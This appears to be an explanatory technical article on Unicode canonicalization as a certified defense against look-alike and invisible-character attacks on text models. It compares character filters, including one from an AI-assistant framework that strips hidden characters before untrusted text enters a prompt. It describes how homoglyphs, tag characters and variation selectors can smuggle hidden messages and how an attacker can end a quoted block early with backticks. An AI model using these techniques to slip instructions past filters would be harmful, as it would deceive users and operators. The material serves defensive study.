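# Unicode canonicalization as a provable defense against look-alike and invisible characters

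## How computers store text, and where look-alike and invisible characters come from

Unicode canonicalization cleans text before a program processes it. A function called the canonicalizer rewrites the incoming characters so that many stored versions of the same visible text become a single version. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes a 2021 case in which two inputs that look the same on a screen produced different translations. Google Translate correctly translated the English input "paypal" into Russian as "PayPal", but when the Cyrillic letter а replaced the Latin a, it returned "папа", the Russian word for "father".

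### From numbers to shapes

A computer stores text as numbers. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all text on the web, assigns each character a number called its code point. Code points are usually written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base 16, with A to F as the extra digits). Latin a is U+0061 and Cyrillic а is U+0430. The range runs from 0 to 10FFFF, or 1,114,112 code points, according to *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, which the non-profit Unicode Consortium maintains. Most code points are still unassigned. Version 18.0, of September 2026, brought the total to 172,808 characters, according to the Consortium's *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026).

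Files and networks carry bytes, so an encoding has to turn code points into bytes and back. The most common encoding is UTF-8, and *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) cites a web survey that found it on 98.3% of websites in July 2024. UTF-8 uses one byte for A, two for £, three for € and four for 𝔸, the double-struck A used in mathematics. It encodes Latin a as the single byte 61 and Cyrillic а as the two bytes D0 B0. The conversion loses nothing in either direction, so the look-alike problem already exists in the code points, and changing the encoding would not fix it.

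A glyph is the shape that a font draws for one or more code points, and the Unicode Standard leaves the design of glyphs to font makers. According to Boucher, software displays text by decoding the bytes into code points, looking up the characters, applying any control characters and then drawing the font's glyphs. Characters and glyphs do not always correspond one to one. An Arabic letter has up to four shapes, depending on its position in the word, and many fonts draw the letters f and i as one joined glyph. Two different code points can also produce the same shape, and then a reader cannot tell from the shape which code point was used.

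A text model receives code points, or the bytes that encode them, rather than the drawn characters, which are all a reader sees. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the stored text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and gives each piece a number. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers learned in training) for each piece. Early systems used a dictionary of whole words and replaced every word outside it with the same placeholder. Later systems mostly use methods such as byte pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary from frequent fragments of words.

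According to Boucher, an invisible character inside a word can make the tokenizer split the word into shorter pieces, and a look-alike letter produces either the placeholder or a piece that was rare in the training data, for which the model has a poor vector. Some tokenizers fall back on raw bytes and so need no placeholder, but the model still receives a different input because the bytes of Cyrillic а differ from those of Latin a.

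Ordinary word-counting software has the same trouble. Di Cristofaro altered the sentence "No matter what, love is love!" with emojis and look-alike letters. A human reader would count eight words in the result. Of three programs that linguists use to analyze collections of text, one counted nine and two counted thirteen.

### Why Unicode contains duplicates and invisible characters

Unicode's designers chose to assign code points to characters, meaning the units of a writing system, rather than to shapes. They merge duplicates only within a script (a set of letters used together, such as Latin or Greek). The French i grec, the German ypsilon and the English wye are therefore all U+0059, the Latin capital Y. Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron have three separate code points, although most fonts draw them with little or no difference.

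The Unicode Consortium gives two reasons for tolerating this ambiguity. First, many older encodings kept the three letters separate, and text has to convert into Unicode and back without loss. Second, merging look-alike letters would break the conversion between capitals and small letters. For example, three capital letters look like a D with a bar through it, and each has a different small letter. If all three capitals shared a code point, software could not determine which small letter to produce.

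Homoglyphs are characters whose glyphs look the same or nearly the same. Unicode's term "confusable" is broader and covers any characters or strings that a reader may mistake for one another, such as "rn" for "m". The oldest case of homoglyph fraud Boucher came across is from July 2000, when someone collected passwords through paypaI.com, which has a capital I in place of the final l in "paypal". Both letters are Latin, so the trick works within a single script.

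Other duplicates come from the encodings that Unicode replaced. East Asian character sets had separate codes for narrow and wide versions of the same letter, and Unicode kept both, such as the ordinary A (U+0041) and the fullwidth Ａ (U+FF21). Older Arabic encodings had separate codes for the positional shapes of each letter, and Unicode has those too. The ISO/IEC 8859 standards encoded ä as one character, while the bibliographic standard ISO 5426 encoded it as a letter and a mark, and Unicode allows both. These duplicates will remain because the Unicode Consortium guarantees that it will never remove a character or move it to another code point.

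Invisible characters exist because plain text sometimes needs instructions about display. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes a class of layout controls that are invisible themselves but affect where lines and words break, which glyphs the software picks and the order in which it sets them. One of these, the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), separates two letters that would otherwise connect, according to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models handle altered program code. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) does the opposite and is used in emojis such as the "face with spiral eyes", which consists of a face (U+1F635), a joiner and a dizziness symbol (U+1F4AB). Software shows these as one picture if the font has it.

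Some invisible characters control writing direction. Computers store Unicode text in logical order, roughly the order in which a person types it. On the screen, Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and English runs from left to right. When a sentence mixes them, a set of rules called the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm determines the display order from each character's built-in direction. These directions do not always produce the intended order, so the standard also includes bidirectional controls, invisible characters that let a writer set the direction explicitly.

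Some control characters are older than Unicode. Backspace, delete and carriage return became part of the American standard ASCII in the 1960s, for use with teletype machines and punched tape, and Unicode kept them for compatibility.

### Equivalent spellings and the four normalization forms

Unicode has a remedy for some of this duplication, based on two kinds of equivalence that the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same abstract character and, when displayed correctly, always look and behave the same. For example, é can be the single code point U+00E9, or an e (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301), which attaches to the letter before it. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, because the sequences represent the same abstract character but may look or behave differently. Fullwidth Ａ and ordinary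 A are equivalent only in this sense, and so are ¼ and 1/4.

Unicode has four normalization forms, each a rule that gives equivalent sequences one spelling. NFD (canonical decomposition) splits characters into their parts, and NFC splits them and then recombines them. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace compatibility variants. The K stands for "compatibility", because C already stood for "composition".

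The procedure first breaks every character into its parts, and those parts into their own parts if they have any. NFD and NFC use only the canonical mappings for this, while NFKD and NFKC also use the compatibility mappings. The software then sorts the combining marks by the class number Unicode assigns to each, so a q with one dot above and one below gets the same spelling whichever dot the writer typed first. NFD and NFKD stop there, but NFC and NFKC go through the string once more and replace letter-and-mark pairs with single characters where Unicode has them.

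| Stored text | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| é as U+0065 U+0301 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| Fullwidth Ａ, U+FF21 | U+FF21 | U+FF21 | U+0041 | U+0041 |
| Long s with dot below, U+017F U+0323 | unchanged | unchanged | U+0073 U+0323 | U+1E63 |
| Cyrillic а, U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 |

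The fourth row involves both operations. The example comes from *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026), a paper on software for comparing transcriptions. NFKD replaces the old-fashioned long s with an ordinary s, and NFKC then merges that s with its dot into one character.

The last row matters most for security. Cyrillic а is unchanged in all four forms because Unicode defines it as a separate letter, not as another spelling of Latin a. Moe and Roald make the same point about confusables in general, which Unicode lists separately. The zero-width space (U+200B) is also unchanged in all four forms, so normalization alone would not have helped Google Translate with "paypal".

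The two K forms can also remove distinctions that carry meaning. For example, they turn 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium therefore warns against applying them blindly to arbitrary text. It compares them to converting everything to capitals, which is useful for some purposes but still changes the text.

### Changing a text without changing its appearance

An imperceptible perturbation is a change to the stored characters that a reader cannot see or is unlikely to notice. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tried such changes on commercial and open-source language systems and distinguished four kinds:

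- Invisible characters: the attacker inserts code points that draw nothing. Example: "fool" with a zero-width space (U+200B) between the two o's.
- Homoglyphs: the attacker replaces a letter by one that looks like it. Example: "believe" with the Cyrillic і (U+0456) as its fourth letter.
- Reorderings: the attacker stores characters in one order and uses bidirectional controls to display them in another. Example: "account", then the right-to-left override U+202E, then 4321, which a reader sees as "account 1234".
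- Deletions: the attacker adds characters together with control characters that erase them from the display. Example: "fo", then v, then a backspace (U+0008), then "ol", which appears as "fool" wherever the display software carries out the backspace.

The threat model, meaning what an attacker is assumed to be able to do, follows from this list. The attacker can choose any stored characters that leave the displayed text unchanged. Boucher also assumes that the attacker can submit texts and see the model's answers but cannot look inside the model, like any customer of a commercial service. Here f is the model, x is the original text and p(x) is the altered text. The attacker succeeds if f(p(x)) differs from f(x) or, when aiming for a particular wrong answer, if f(p(x)) equals that answer.

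An attacker who hides changes in text has an advantage over one who tampers with photographs, because changes to a photograph's pixels become visible once they are large enough, while a text can contain any number of invisible characters. Boucher gives the example of the string "123" followed by 97 zero-width non-joiners, which is 100 characters long but looks like three to a reader.

The altered characters also have to reach their target. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, found that invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact over both SMS and its successor RCS, and looked identical on Android and iOS phones. Deletions are harder to deliver because most systems leave out erased characters when a user copies text, so the attacker usually has to send the characters to the model directly. An innocent person can unknowingly deliver the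 other kinds. Boucher imagines a fraudster who advertises a drug under an altered spelling of its name; a reader who copies the name into a search engine finds only the fraudster's own pages.

Displayed text can count as "the same" even if it changes slightly. Boucher calls a change imperceptible if correct display software shows no difference, or if the difference is too slight for an average reader with common fonts to notice. The second test depends on the reader and the font. A character that is invisible in one font could appear as a visible mark in another, and two letters that look identical in one typeface may be easy to tell apart in another. No program can decide such questions from code points alone. A defender who wants a proof therefore needs a fixed list of permitted changes. The texts that those changes can produce from a given input form its perturbation set.

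A certificate is a proof that the model's output is the same for every member of a perturbation set, including members nobody has tried. Surviving a set of tested attacks shows only that those attacks failed. Boucher's search ran for at most ten rounds with 32 candidate texts, and Boucher notes that a longer search would probably find more damaging attacks.

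## Why mapping variants to one form gives a guarantee

Perturbation sets are usually far too large to test member by member. Canonicalization makes this unnecessary by converting every member to the same string before the model runs. The model then cannot treat them differently, however fragile it is. The proof is short and requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings.

### The proof

Let c be the canonicalizer and g the model behind it, which can be a spam filter, a translation system or a chatbot. The whole system is f(x) = g(c(x)), so the model receives only the canonical form of the input x. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses the same construction against deliberate typing errors. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) applies it to computer programs rewritten to hide who wrote them.

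The attacker has a list of permitted edits, such as replacing a Latin a with a Cyrillic а or inserting a zero-width space at any position. The notation x → z means that one permitted edit turns x into z. The attacker can make any finite number of edits, so the perturbation set of x consists of x and every text reachable by a chain x → x₁ → … → xₖ.

**Claim.** Suppose c(x) = c(z) whenever x → z. Then f gives the same output for x and every text in the perturbation set of x.

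**Proof.** In any chain from x to xₖ, each arrow is one permitted edit, so c(x) = c(x₁) = … = c(xₖ). The model therefore receives the same string for x and xₖ, and f(x) = g(c(x)) = g(c(xₖ)) = f(xₖ).

The length of the chain doesn't affect the result, so the guarantee holds however much of the text the attacker alters. The proof assumes only that g always produces the same output for the same input. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random doesn't meet this condition, but its probability of giving any particular answer is still the same for every variant. The defender also doesn't need to keep anything secret. Wang and colleagues point out that their theoretical results hold even against an attacker who knows everything about the model and its training.

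They also show that a defender must merge the variants to get this kind of robustness. They treat every possible input as a point and every permitted edit as an arrow between two points. Points linked by arrows, regardless of direction, form a component. A model resists every attack on every input in a component if and only if it gives them all the same answer, because robustness requires the same answer at both ends of each arrow. It is therefore enough for a canonicalizer to map every input in a component to one fixed member, and any member will do.

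Finding the one form that represents all variants is much easier for characters than for program code. For code, it takes a lot of computation because the number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of permitted rewritings. Wang and colleagues instead used a fast procedure that returns the exact form or something close to it, so in practice they gave up part of the guarantee.

### A table of characters

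The simplest canonicalizer is a table m that gives each code point a replacement string. To compute c(x), software looks up each character of x in turn and joins the results:

c(x₁x₂…xₙ) = m(x₁)m(x₂)…m(xₙ)

Look-alikes share an entry in m, so Latin a and Cyrillic а both map to a. Invisible characters on the list map to the empty string, and every other character maps to itself.

This table meets the condition in the claim. If the attacker swaps a character for one of its look-alikes, only one piece of the result could change, and the table gives the same piece for both characters. If the attacker inserts or removes an invisible character, the result only gains or loses an empty piece. So no single edit changes c(x), and by the proof no sequence of edits changes f(x). Checking the condition takes one pass through the table, which has at most one entry per code point. Steps whose result depends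 on neighboring characters, such as joining a letter to the accent after it, need a separate argument.

Suppose a text contains "paypal" with a Cyrillic а as its second letter and a zero-width space right after that letter. The lookups produce p, a, nothing, y, p, a and l, which join into the ordinary Latin "paypal". A translation system that receives this canonicalizer's output would get the same six letters for both spellings, so it could not translate them differently.

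Suppose that every letter has three look-alikes, which gives the attacker four choices per letter. A sentence of 40 letters, ignoring the spaces, then has 4⁴⁰ spellings, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 38 million years. If the attacker may also put at most one zero-width space in each of the 41 gaps before, between and after the letters, the number rises to about 2.7 × 10³⁶. With no limit on the number of zero-width spaces, the set is infinite. All these texts have the same canonical form, so running the model once on that form gives the answer for all of them.

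Typing errors produce a similar number of variants. Jones and colleagues count 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable" when each word may contain one typo that doesn't change its first or last letter.

### Applying the canonicalizer twice

A canonicalizer c is idempotent if applying it a second time changes nothing, so that c(c(x)) = c(x). The guarantee does not depend on this property, because the proof never applies c twice. For example, if a table maps Latin a and Cyrillic а to b, and maps b to d, then f still gives the two versions of a the same answer because both become b, even though a second pass would turn b into d.

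The canonical form does not have to be text. Jones and colleagues allow encodings to be arbitrary labels, in which case a second pass makes no sense. But when they used the language model BERT, they represented each group of words by its most frequent member, because BERT had learned from ordinary words. For the same reason, Latin a is a better canonical form than an invented symbol for a and its look-alikes in English text.

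Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) study the general theory of canonicalization in *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, mostly for data with geometric or algebraic symmetries. They single out canonicalizers whose output is one of the input's variants. They prove that a canonicalizer keeps all the information an invariant model could use exactly when its outputs can be converted into variants of their inputs, with different outputs staying different. A canonicalizer can therefore keep all this information even if its output is not a variant of the input.

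If c(x) is a variant of x, idempotence follows from the guarantee: x and c(x) must have the same canonical form, so c(x) = c(c(x)). If such a canonicalizer is not idempotent, its guarantee fails for some strings. *Preparation, Enforcement, and Comparison of Internationalized Strings Representing Nicknames* (Saint-Andre, 2017), an internet standard for display names, gives a real case. To compare two nicknames, software converts them to lowercase and then applies NFKC. The Greek symbol ϔ (U+03D4) has no lowercase form in Unicode, so the first step leaves it unchanged, and NFKC then turns it into the capital Ϋ (U+03AB). A second pass turns that capital into ϋ (U+03CB).

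One pass turns the input ϔ into Ϋ and the input Ϋ into ϋ. NFKC treats the two inputs as equivalent, but a model given the output would receive different strings. Under the standard, programmers should repeat the rules until the string stops changing, and reject it if it is still changing after three additional passes.

Because canonicalization is idempotent, several programs can apply it to the same text in turn and the result is the same as applying it once. Idempotence also lets software test whether a text is already canonical by checking whether c(x) = x, which is how the Unicode Consortium defines the test for each of its normalization forms.

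### Accuracy under attack, and answers that are wrong anyway

Jones and colleagues distinguish three ways to measure a classifier. Standard accuracy is the share of ordinary test texts that it labels correctly. Attack accuracy is the share it labels correctly after a particular attack program has altered the texts. Robust accuracy is the share for which it is correct on every member of the perturbation set:

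robust accuracy = average over test texts of min 1[f(x′) = y], with the minimum over all x′ in B(x)

Here y is the correct label for x, B(x) is the perturbation set, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 0 if the model misclassifies even one variant.

Attack accuracy can be much higher than robust accuracy, because the attack program may miss a variant that the model misclassifies. For most systems, nobody can compute robust accuracy directly, because there are too many variants to try. With a canonicalizer that meets the condition in the claim, f(x′) is the same for all x′ in B(x), so the minimum is 1[g(c(x)) = y]. Standard, attack and robust accuracy are therefore equal, and the defender can measure them by running the model once on each canonicalized test text.

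Suppose a spam filter correctly labels 94 of 100 canonicalized test messages. An attacker limited to the permitted edits cannot lower that score, but the filter also mislabels every permitted variant of the other six messages. If it passes a fraudulent message about an unpaid parcel fee, it passes every look-alike version too. The guarantee is invariance, meaning that the filter's answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. The guarantee also doesn't cover rewording, which takes the message outside the perturbation set.

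### Stability and fidelity

Invariance alone is easy to achieve, because a canonicalizer that maps every text to the empty string makes any model invariant but also useless. Jones and colleagues define an encoding's "stability" as how often it gives a text and all its variants the same form, and its "fidelity" as how well models can still do their job with the encoded text. The empty-string mapping has perfect stability, whereas an encoding that leaves every text unchanged has perfect fidelity.

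With typos, giving every variant of a word the same encoding conflicts with keeping different words distinct, because different words can turn into the same misspelling. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so a fully stable encoding has to put them in one group. These links also form chains, so words that share no typo, such as "at" and "about", can end up in the same group. Look-alike characters can chain in this way too. If the list lets an attacker replace 1 with l, and l with capital I, the encoding has to merge all three to give a guarantee.

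Jones and colleagues built two encodings from the 100,000 most frequent words that met their criteria. One merges every chain completely, while the other merges two groups only if the gain in stability outweighs the loss of fidelity. The table gives average accuracy on six language tasks. For the three systems without an encoding, only attack accuracy was feasible to measure, and their true robust accuracy could be much lower.

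| System | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computed |
| BERT, trained with added typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computed |
| BERT behind a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computed |
| BERT with complete merging | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced merging | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The balanced encoding lowers standard accuracy by about ten points, which is a large loss, but plain BERT is close to useless under attack. A preprocessing step that usually repairs the text is not enough. The typo corrector sometimes picks the wrong word, and an attacker can search for misspellings that make it do so.

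Neither encoding is perfectly stable. The balanced one mapped all the misspellings of a text to a single encoding for 66% of the test examples in a film review task, but for only 25% in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The remaining texts usually had only a few encodings each, so Jones and colleagues could still compute robust accuracy by running them all through the model.

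A character table that meets the condition in the claim is perfectly stable for the edits on its list, so only its fidelity is in doubt. Fidelity depends on the task. In an example from Jones and colleagues, an encoding can merge the numbers 2 and 6 if the task is to tell odd from even, but not if the task is to find the remainder after division by 3. A table can therefore suit one text system but damage another that needs the distinctions it removes.

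Any defense against a given list of edits loses some accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that if the attacker can undo every permitted edit with other permitted edits, the best canonicalizing system has the same robust accuracy as the best possible model of any kind. Swapping look-alikes in both directions meets this condition, as does inserting invisible characters if the attacker can also delete them.

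When edits can't be reversed, canonicalization can lose more accuracy than necessary. Wang and colleagues imagine a text x that an attacker can turn into z₁ or z₂, but not back. Suppose x makes up 2% of the inputs, z₁ and z₂ make up 49% each, and all three have different correct labels. A canonicalizing system has to give all three the same label, so it is right at most 49% of the time. A model that labels only z₁ and z₂ correctly has a robust accuracy of 98%.

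### Mapping or rejecting

A system can also refuse a suspicious text instead of rewriting it. The strictest version accepts a text only if it is already in canonical form. If the canonicalization function c is idempotent, the system accepts one text from each family with the same canonical form and refuses the rest. This guarantees that every text in a family gets either the same answer or a refusal, which is weaker than guaranteeing that they all get the same answer.

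Whether this is good enough depends on whom a refusal affects. Someone who picks a user name with a forbidden character can choose another name. But if an attacker can tamper with other people's text, adding one zero-width space to each message is enough to block them all. In the spam filter example, a system that maps variants to one form still labels 94 of the 100 messages correctly after such an attack, while a system that rejects messages with forbidden characters doesn't label any at all.

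Rejection does not provide even the weaker guarantee if the system accepts two variants of the same text. A company with English and Russian customers might allow all Latin and all Cyrillic letters. Both spellings of "paypal" would then pass the check, and the model would receive two different strings.

Refusing does alert someone to the tampering, whereas mapping removes the evidence unless the system keeps a record of the original. For nicknames, Saint-Andre recommends that software map characters where it can and reject the string only where mapping is impossible. Such a system gives the same answer for the edits it maps, and either that answer or a refusal for the others. The standard also requires a check for an empty result after mapping. A system that deletes invisible characters needs the same check, since a message made up only of such characters becomes empty.

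### Comparison with randomized smoothing

Without a canonicalizer, a defender could in principle run the model on every variant of a text and average the outputs, which would give the same result whichever variant came in. Ma and colleagues note that this becomes impossible when there are too many variants, and that averaging over a random sample loses exact invariance. Randomized smoothing, a common way to certify large models, also relies on random samples, but it derives a more limited guarantee from them.

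*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method. The defender runs an ordinary classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common label. A small change to the input shifts each label's share of the votes only slightly. If the winning label leads by enough, a formula gives a certified radius, an amount of change within which the winner provably stays the same.

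Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, make the altered copies by deleting words at random. "The film was dull" and "the movie was dull" can both shrink to "was dull", so two texts that differ by a few words often leave the same remnant. This is why deletion alone can protect against inserted and replaced words as well. The certified radius, in words, is

r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2)⌋

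where p is the probability of deleting each word, μ₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes, μ₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.9, μ₁ = 0.95 and μ₂ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 5.7, so the certificate covers five changed words. Even a unanimous vote gives only six. A higher deletion rate raises this ceiling but leaves the classifier with less text to work from.

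Huang and colleagues used 1,000 random copies for each prediction and 4,000 more for the radius, with a confidence level of 95%. In the main results for five collections of text, the median radius was between two and eight words, and smoothing lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. The film reviews in one collection averaged 231 words and had a median radius of two. An attacker can put a look-alike letter in every word of a review without any visible change, which alters far more words than the certificate covers.

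*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improves the method by adjusting the deletion rate to the length of the text. This increased the median number of texts a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but the radius is still finite and holds only with a stated probability. Other certificates are also defined by a number of edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) covers a fixed number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters, and *CluCERT* (2025), which is about large language models, covers a number of changed tokens.

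Certification also still takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) puts it at around 2,000 model runs per input. In an experiment with images, a substitute for the certificate reduced this to 51, but it guarantees only that, on average over future inputs, the system approves a changed answer in at most a chosen share of cases, such as 5%. It also certified only 56% of the images, compared with 70% for the original certificate. With either kind of certificate, the system is supposed to abstain when an input fails the check, even though some of those inputs are safe, so an attacker can cause refusals here too.

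A character table needs one lookup per character and one model run, and its guarantee involves no probability. But it covers only the edits on its list, so an unlisted look-alike reaches the model unchanged. Smoothing covers a few changes of any kind, including unlisted look-alikes and completely different words. That breadth can be a drawback, because removing "not" from a review may reverse its meaning, and the certificate would still guarantee the same label.

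Wang and colleagues suggest that a defender first normalize away the reversible edits, then train the model on attacks that use the remaining ones. A defender can also apply smoothing after normalization, since g can be any model. An attacker could then make any number of listed character edits and up to r word changes, counted in the canonical text, without changing the answer. This guarantee would hold at the confidence level of the smoothing certificate.

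## Removing characters that display nothing

To remove invisible characters, the defender has to decide which code points the character table deletes. Unicode has more than 400 characters that normally display nothing, in unrelated parts of the standard, so the short lists of well-known ones that programmers often write are incomplete. Unicode's data files include longer lists, but the one programmers usually use misses most invisible characters and contains some visible ones.

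### What invisible characters are for

Thai, Khmer, Myanmar and Japanese writers do not normally put spaces between words, so software has trouble finding places to break a line. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks where a line can break, and the word joiner (U+2060) prevents a break. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a word joiner after the e in "base+delta" stops a line from ending there. The zero-width non-joiner and joiner (U+200C and U+200D) affect how neighboring characters connect, not where lines break, and Persian and several Indian scripts need them.

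U+FEFF was the original word joiner, but it is more commonly used as the byte order mark. Some encodings store characters in units of two bytes, and computers differ in which byte they put first. If a file starts with U+FEFF, a program can tell which order it uses, because the first two bytes are either FE FF or FF FE. If someone joins two such files without removing the second mark, it ends up in the middle of the text, so this character can occur in documents written without any intent to deceive.

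The soft hyphen (U+00AD) marks a point where software may divide a word at the end of a line. The word "therapist" with a soft hyphen after "ther" looks normal in the middle of a line, and a hyphen appears only if the line breaks there.

The combining grapheme joiner (U+034F) keeps two accents in the order the writer typed them when normalization would otherwise reorder them. Despite its name, it does not join characters. It also affects alphabetical sorting. Slovak dictionaries treat "ch" as one letter, but sorting software treats it as two if there is a joiner between the c and the h.

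The 97 tag characters are invisible and include a counterpart for every printable ASCII character, so an attacker can write whole English sentences in them. The Unicode Consortium added them to label the language of plain text, later discouraged that use, and then gave all but one of them a new role in emoji sequences.

The 256 variation selectors choose how the character before them is drawn, such as a plain or an emoji-style #, or one of two forms of a Chinese character. A selector has this effect only in combinations that the Unicode Consortium has listed, and otherwise changes nothing on the screen. One selector can encode one byte of hidden data, because a byte also has 256 possible values.

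Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, and the four Hangul fillers (U+115F, U+1160, U+3164 and U+FFA0) stand in for a missing consonant or vowel. The empty Braille cell (U+2800) has no raised dots, and most fonts draw it as a blank as wide as any other Braille cell.

### The format category, Cf

The Unicode Character Database records the properties of every character, including its general category, a two-letter code such as Lu for capital letters. Format characters have the code Cf. They include the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, the word joiner, the byte order mark, the soft hyphen, the tags and the bidirectional controls.

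Deleting everything in Cf is therefore an obvious filter, and *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a detector of AI-written text. The filter misses variation selectors and the combining grapheme joiner, which have the category Mn, as ordinary accents do. It also misses Hangul fillers, which count as letters (Lo), and the empty Braille cell, which counts as a symbol (So). An attacker who knows that a system filters by Cf can use any of these instead.

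The detector of Mady and colleagues also removes combining marks, which may include variation selectors, depending on how it identifies marks. A program that checks for the category Mn will delete the selectors. Some programs instead check for a nonzero combining class, the number normalization uses to sort accents. These programs don't remove variation selectors or the combining grapheme joiner, because both have class 0.

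A Cf filter also deletes characters that readers can see. Version 17.0 of the database has 170 characters in Cf, and 32 of them should be visible when software does not support them. Thirteen are signs such as the Arabic year sign (U+0601), which software draws together with the digits that follow it. Sixteen control the arrangement of Egyptian hieroglyphs.

The other three separate a text from a note about it, such as a guide to pronunciation. Deleting only these markers makes the note run into the text. The Consortium warns that the result may be unreadable or even mean the opposite, and recommends either keeping everything or deleting the note along with its markers.

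### The property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point

The database has a better list, called Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. It was originally meant for display, and according to the Unicode Consortium it identifies the characters that software should leave undrawn if it does not support them. When software lacks a font for a Hindi letter, it should draw a box so that the reader knows something is there. A box would be wrong for a joiner, which has no shape even in software that supports it.

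Davis (2011) quotes the formula from an early data file. That version starts with a short list of special cases, adds category Cf and the variation selectors, and then subtracts white space and the three note markers. The current version also subtracts the Arabic signs and the hieroglyph controls. In Unicode 17.0, 405 assigned characters have the property. Of these, 138 are in Cf, and 256 of the rest are variation selectors.

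The property also covers three ranges in which the Consortium plans to put future invisible characters: U+2060 to U+206F, U+FFF0 to U+FFF8, and U+E0000 to U+E0FFF. Most of the 4,121 code points in these ranges are still unassigned. A filter that deletes every code point with the property today will also delete any invisible character that a later version adds there, whereas a Cf filter will miss it until the filter's Unicode data is updated.

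Control characters and private-use characters do not have the property. Private-use characters are code points whose meaning and shape users agree on among themselves, so a font can draw one as a blank. For security reasons, the Consortium wants software to show a visible substitute for any character of either kind that it cannot interpret.

Software libraries, including the one documented in Servo's *DefaultIgnorableCodePoint*, can look up the property, so a programmer does not have to type the list. The Unicode operation NFKC_CaseFold also removes these characters, but it ignores the difference between capital and small letters too, which suits user names better than text for a language model.

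The Consortium already advises against using any character with this property in user names and other identifiers. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025) classifies all these characters as restricted, including the two joiners since version 15.0. This advice does not extend to ordinary text.

The table compares four filters. The first is a published short list from the software enclawed.

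| Characters | Short list (enclawed) | Category Cf | Default_Ignorable_Code_Point | NFKC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, non-joiner, joiner | deletes | deletes | deletes | keeps |
| Word joiner, byte order mark | deletes | deletes | deletes | keeps |
| Soft hyphen | keeps | deletes | deletes | keeps |
| Combining grapheme joiner | keeps | keeps | deletes | keeps |
| 97 tag characters | keeps | deletes | deletes | keeps |
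| 256 variation selectors | keeps | keeps | deletes | keeps |
| Four Hangul fillers | keeps | keeps | deletes | turns two into U+1160 |
| Empty Braille cell | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Arabic year sign (visible) | keeps | deletes | keeps | keeps |
| 16 spaces other than U+0020 | keeps | keeps | keeps | turns 15 into U+0020 |

NFKC does not delete any of the invisible characters in the table. It replaces the Hangul fillers U+3164 and U+FFA0 with another filler, U+1160, which is also invisible.

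### A published short list

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security framework for personal AI assistants. One of its functions cleans text from untrusted sources, such as chat messages and retrieved documents, before the text enters a model's prompt. It deletes five zero-width characters (U+200B, U+200C, U+200D, U+2060 and U+FEFF) and nine bidirectional controls.

These are the best-known invisible characters, but the function leaves in the soft hyphen, the combining grapheme joiner, tag characters, variation selectors and Hangul fillers. Metere says the function is for the most common tricks and does not promise a complete defense against malicious instructions in a prompt. An attacker can still use an invisible character that the function doesn't remove, and tag characters and variation selectors can carry hidden messages.

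A line of three backticks marks the end of a quoted block, so an attacker can include such a line to end the quotation early. To prevent this, the function's last step puts a zero-width character back in, just before the backticks. This step depends only on the cleaned text, so variants that cleaning made identical stay identical. But if another program later deletes all default-ignorable characters, it also deletes this protection.

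### One word under two filters

Suppose an attacker stores "therapist" as these eleven code points:

t h e r U+00AD a p i U+200B s t

A filter based on Default_Ignorable_Code_Point deletes the soft hyphen and the zero-width space, so the model receives the nine letters of the ordinary word. The result would be the same with a thousand of each in any positions, so inserting characters that the filter deletes cannot change the model's answer.

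The enclawed list deletes only the zero-width space. The model then receives ten code points, including the soft hyphen, and may treat the word differently. An attacker who puts at most one soft hyphen in each of the eight gaps between the word's letters can make 2⁸ = 256 versions. The enclawed list passes all 256 to the model as different strings, while the longer list turns them into one.

Some of these insertions visibly change the text. Software can draw digits on either side of a fraction slash (U+2044) as a formatted fraction, but an invisible character among the digits prevents this. An invisible character between a letter and its accent can make a dotted circle appear. The filter deletes these characters too, so the guarantee also covers some changes that a reader would notice.

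### Deleting only misplaced characters

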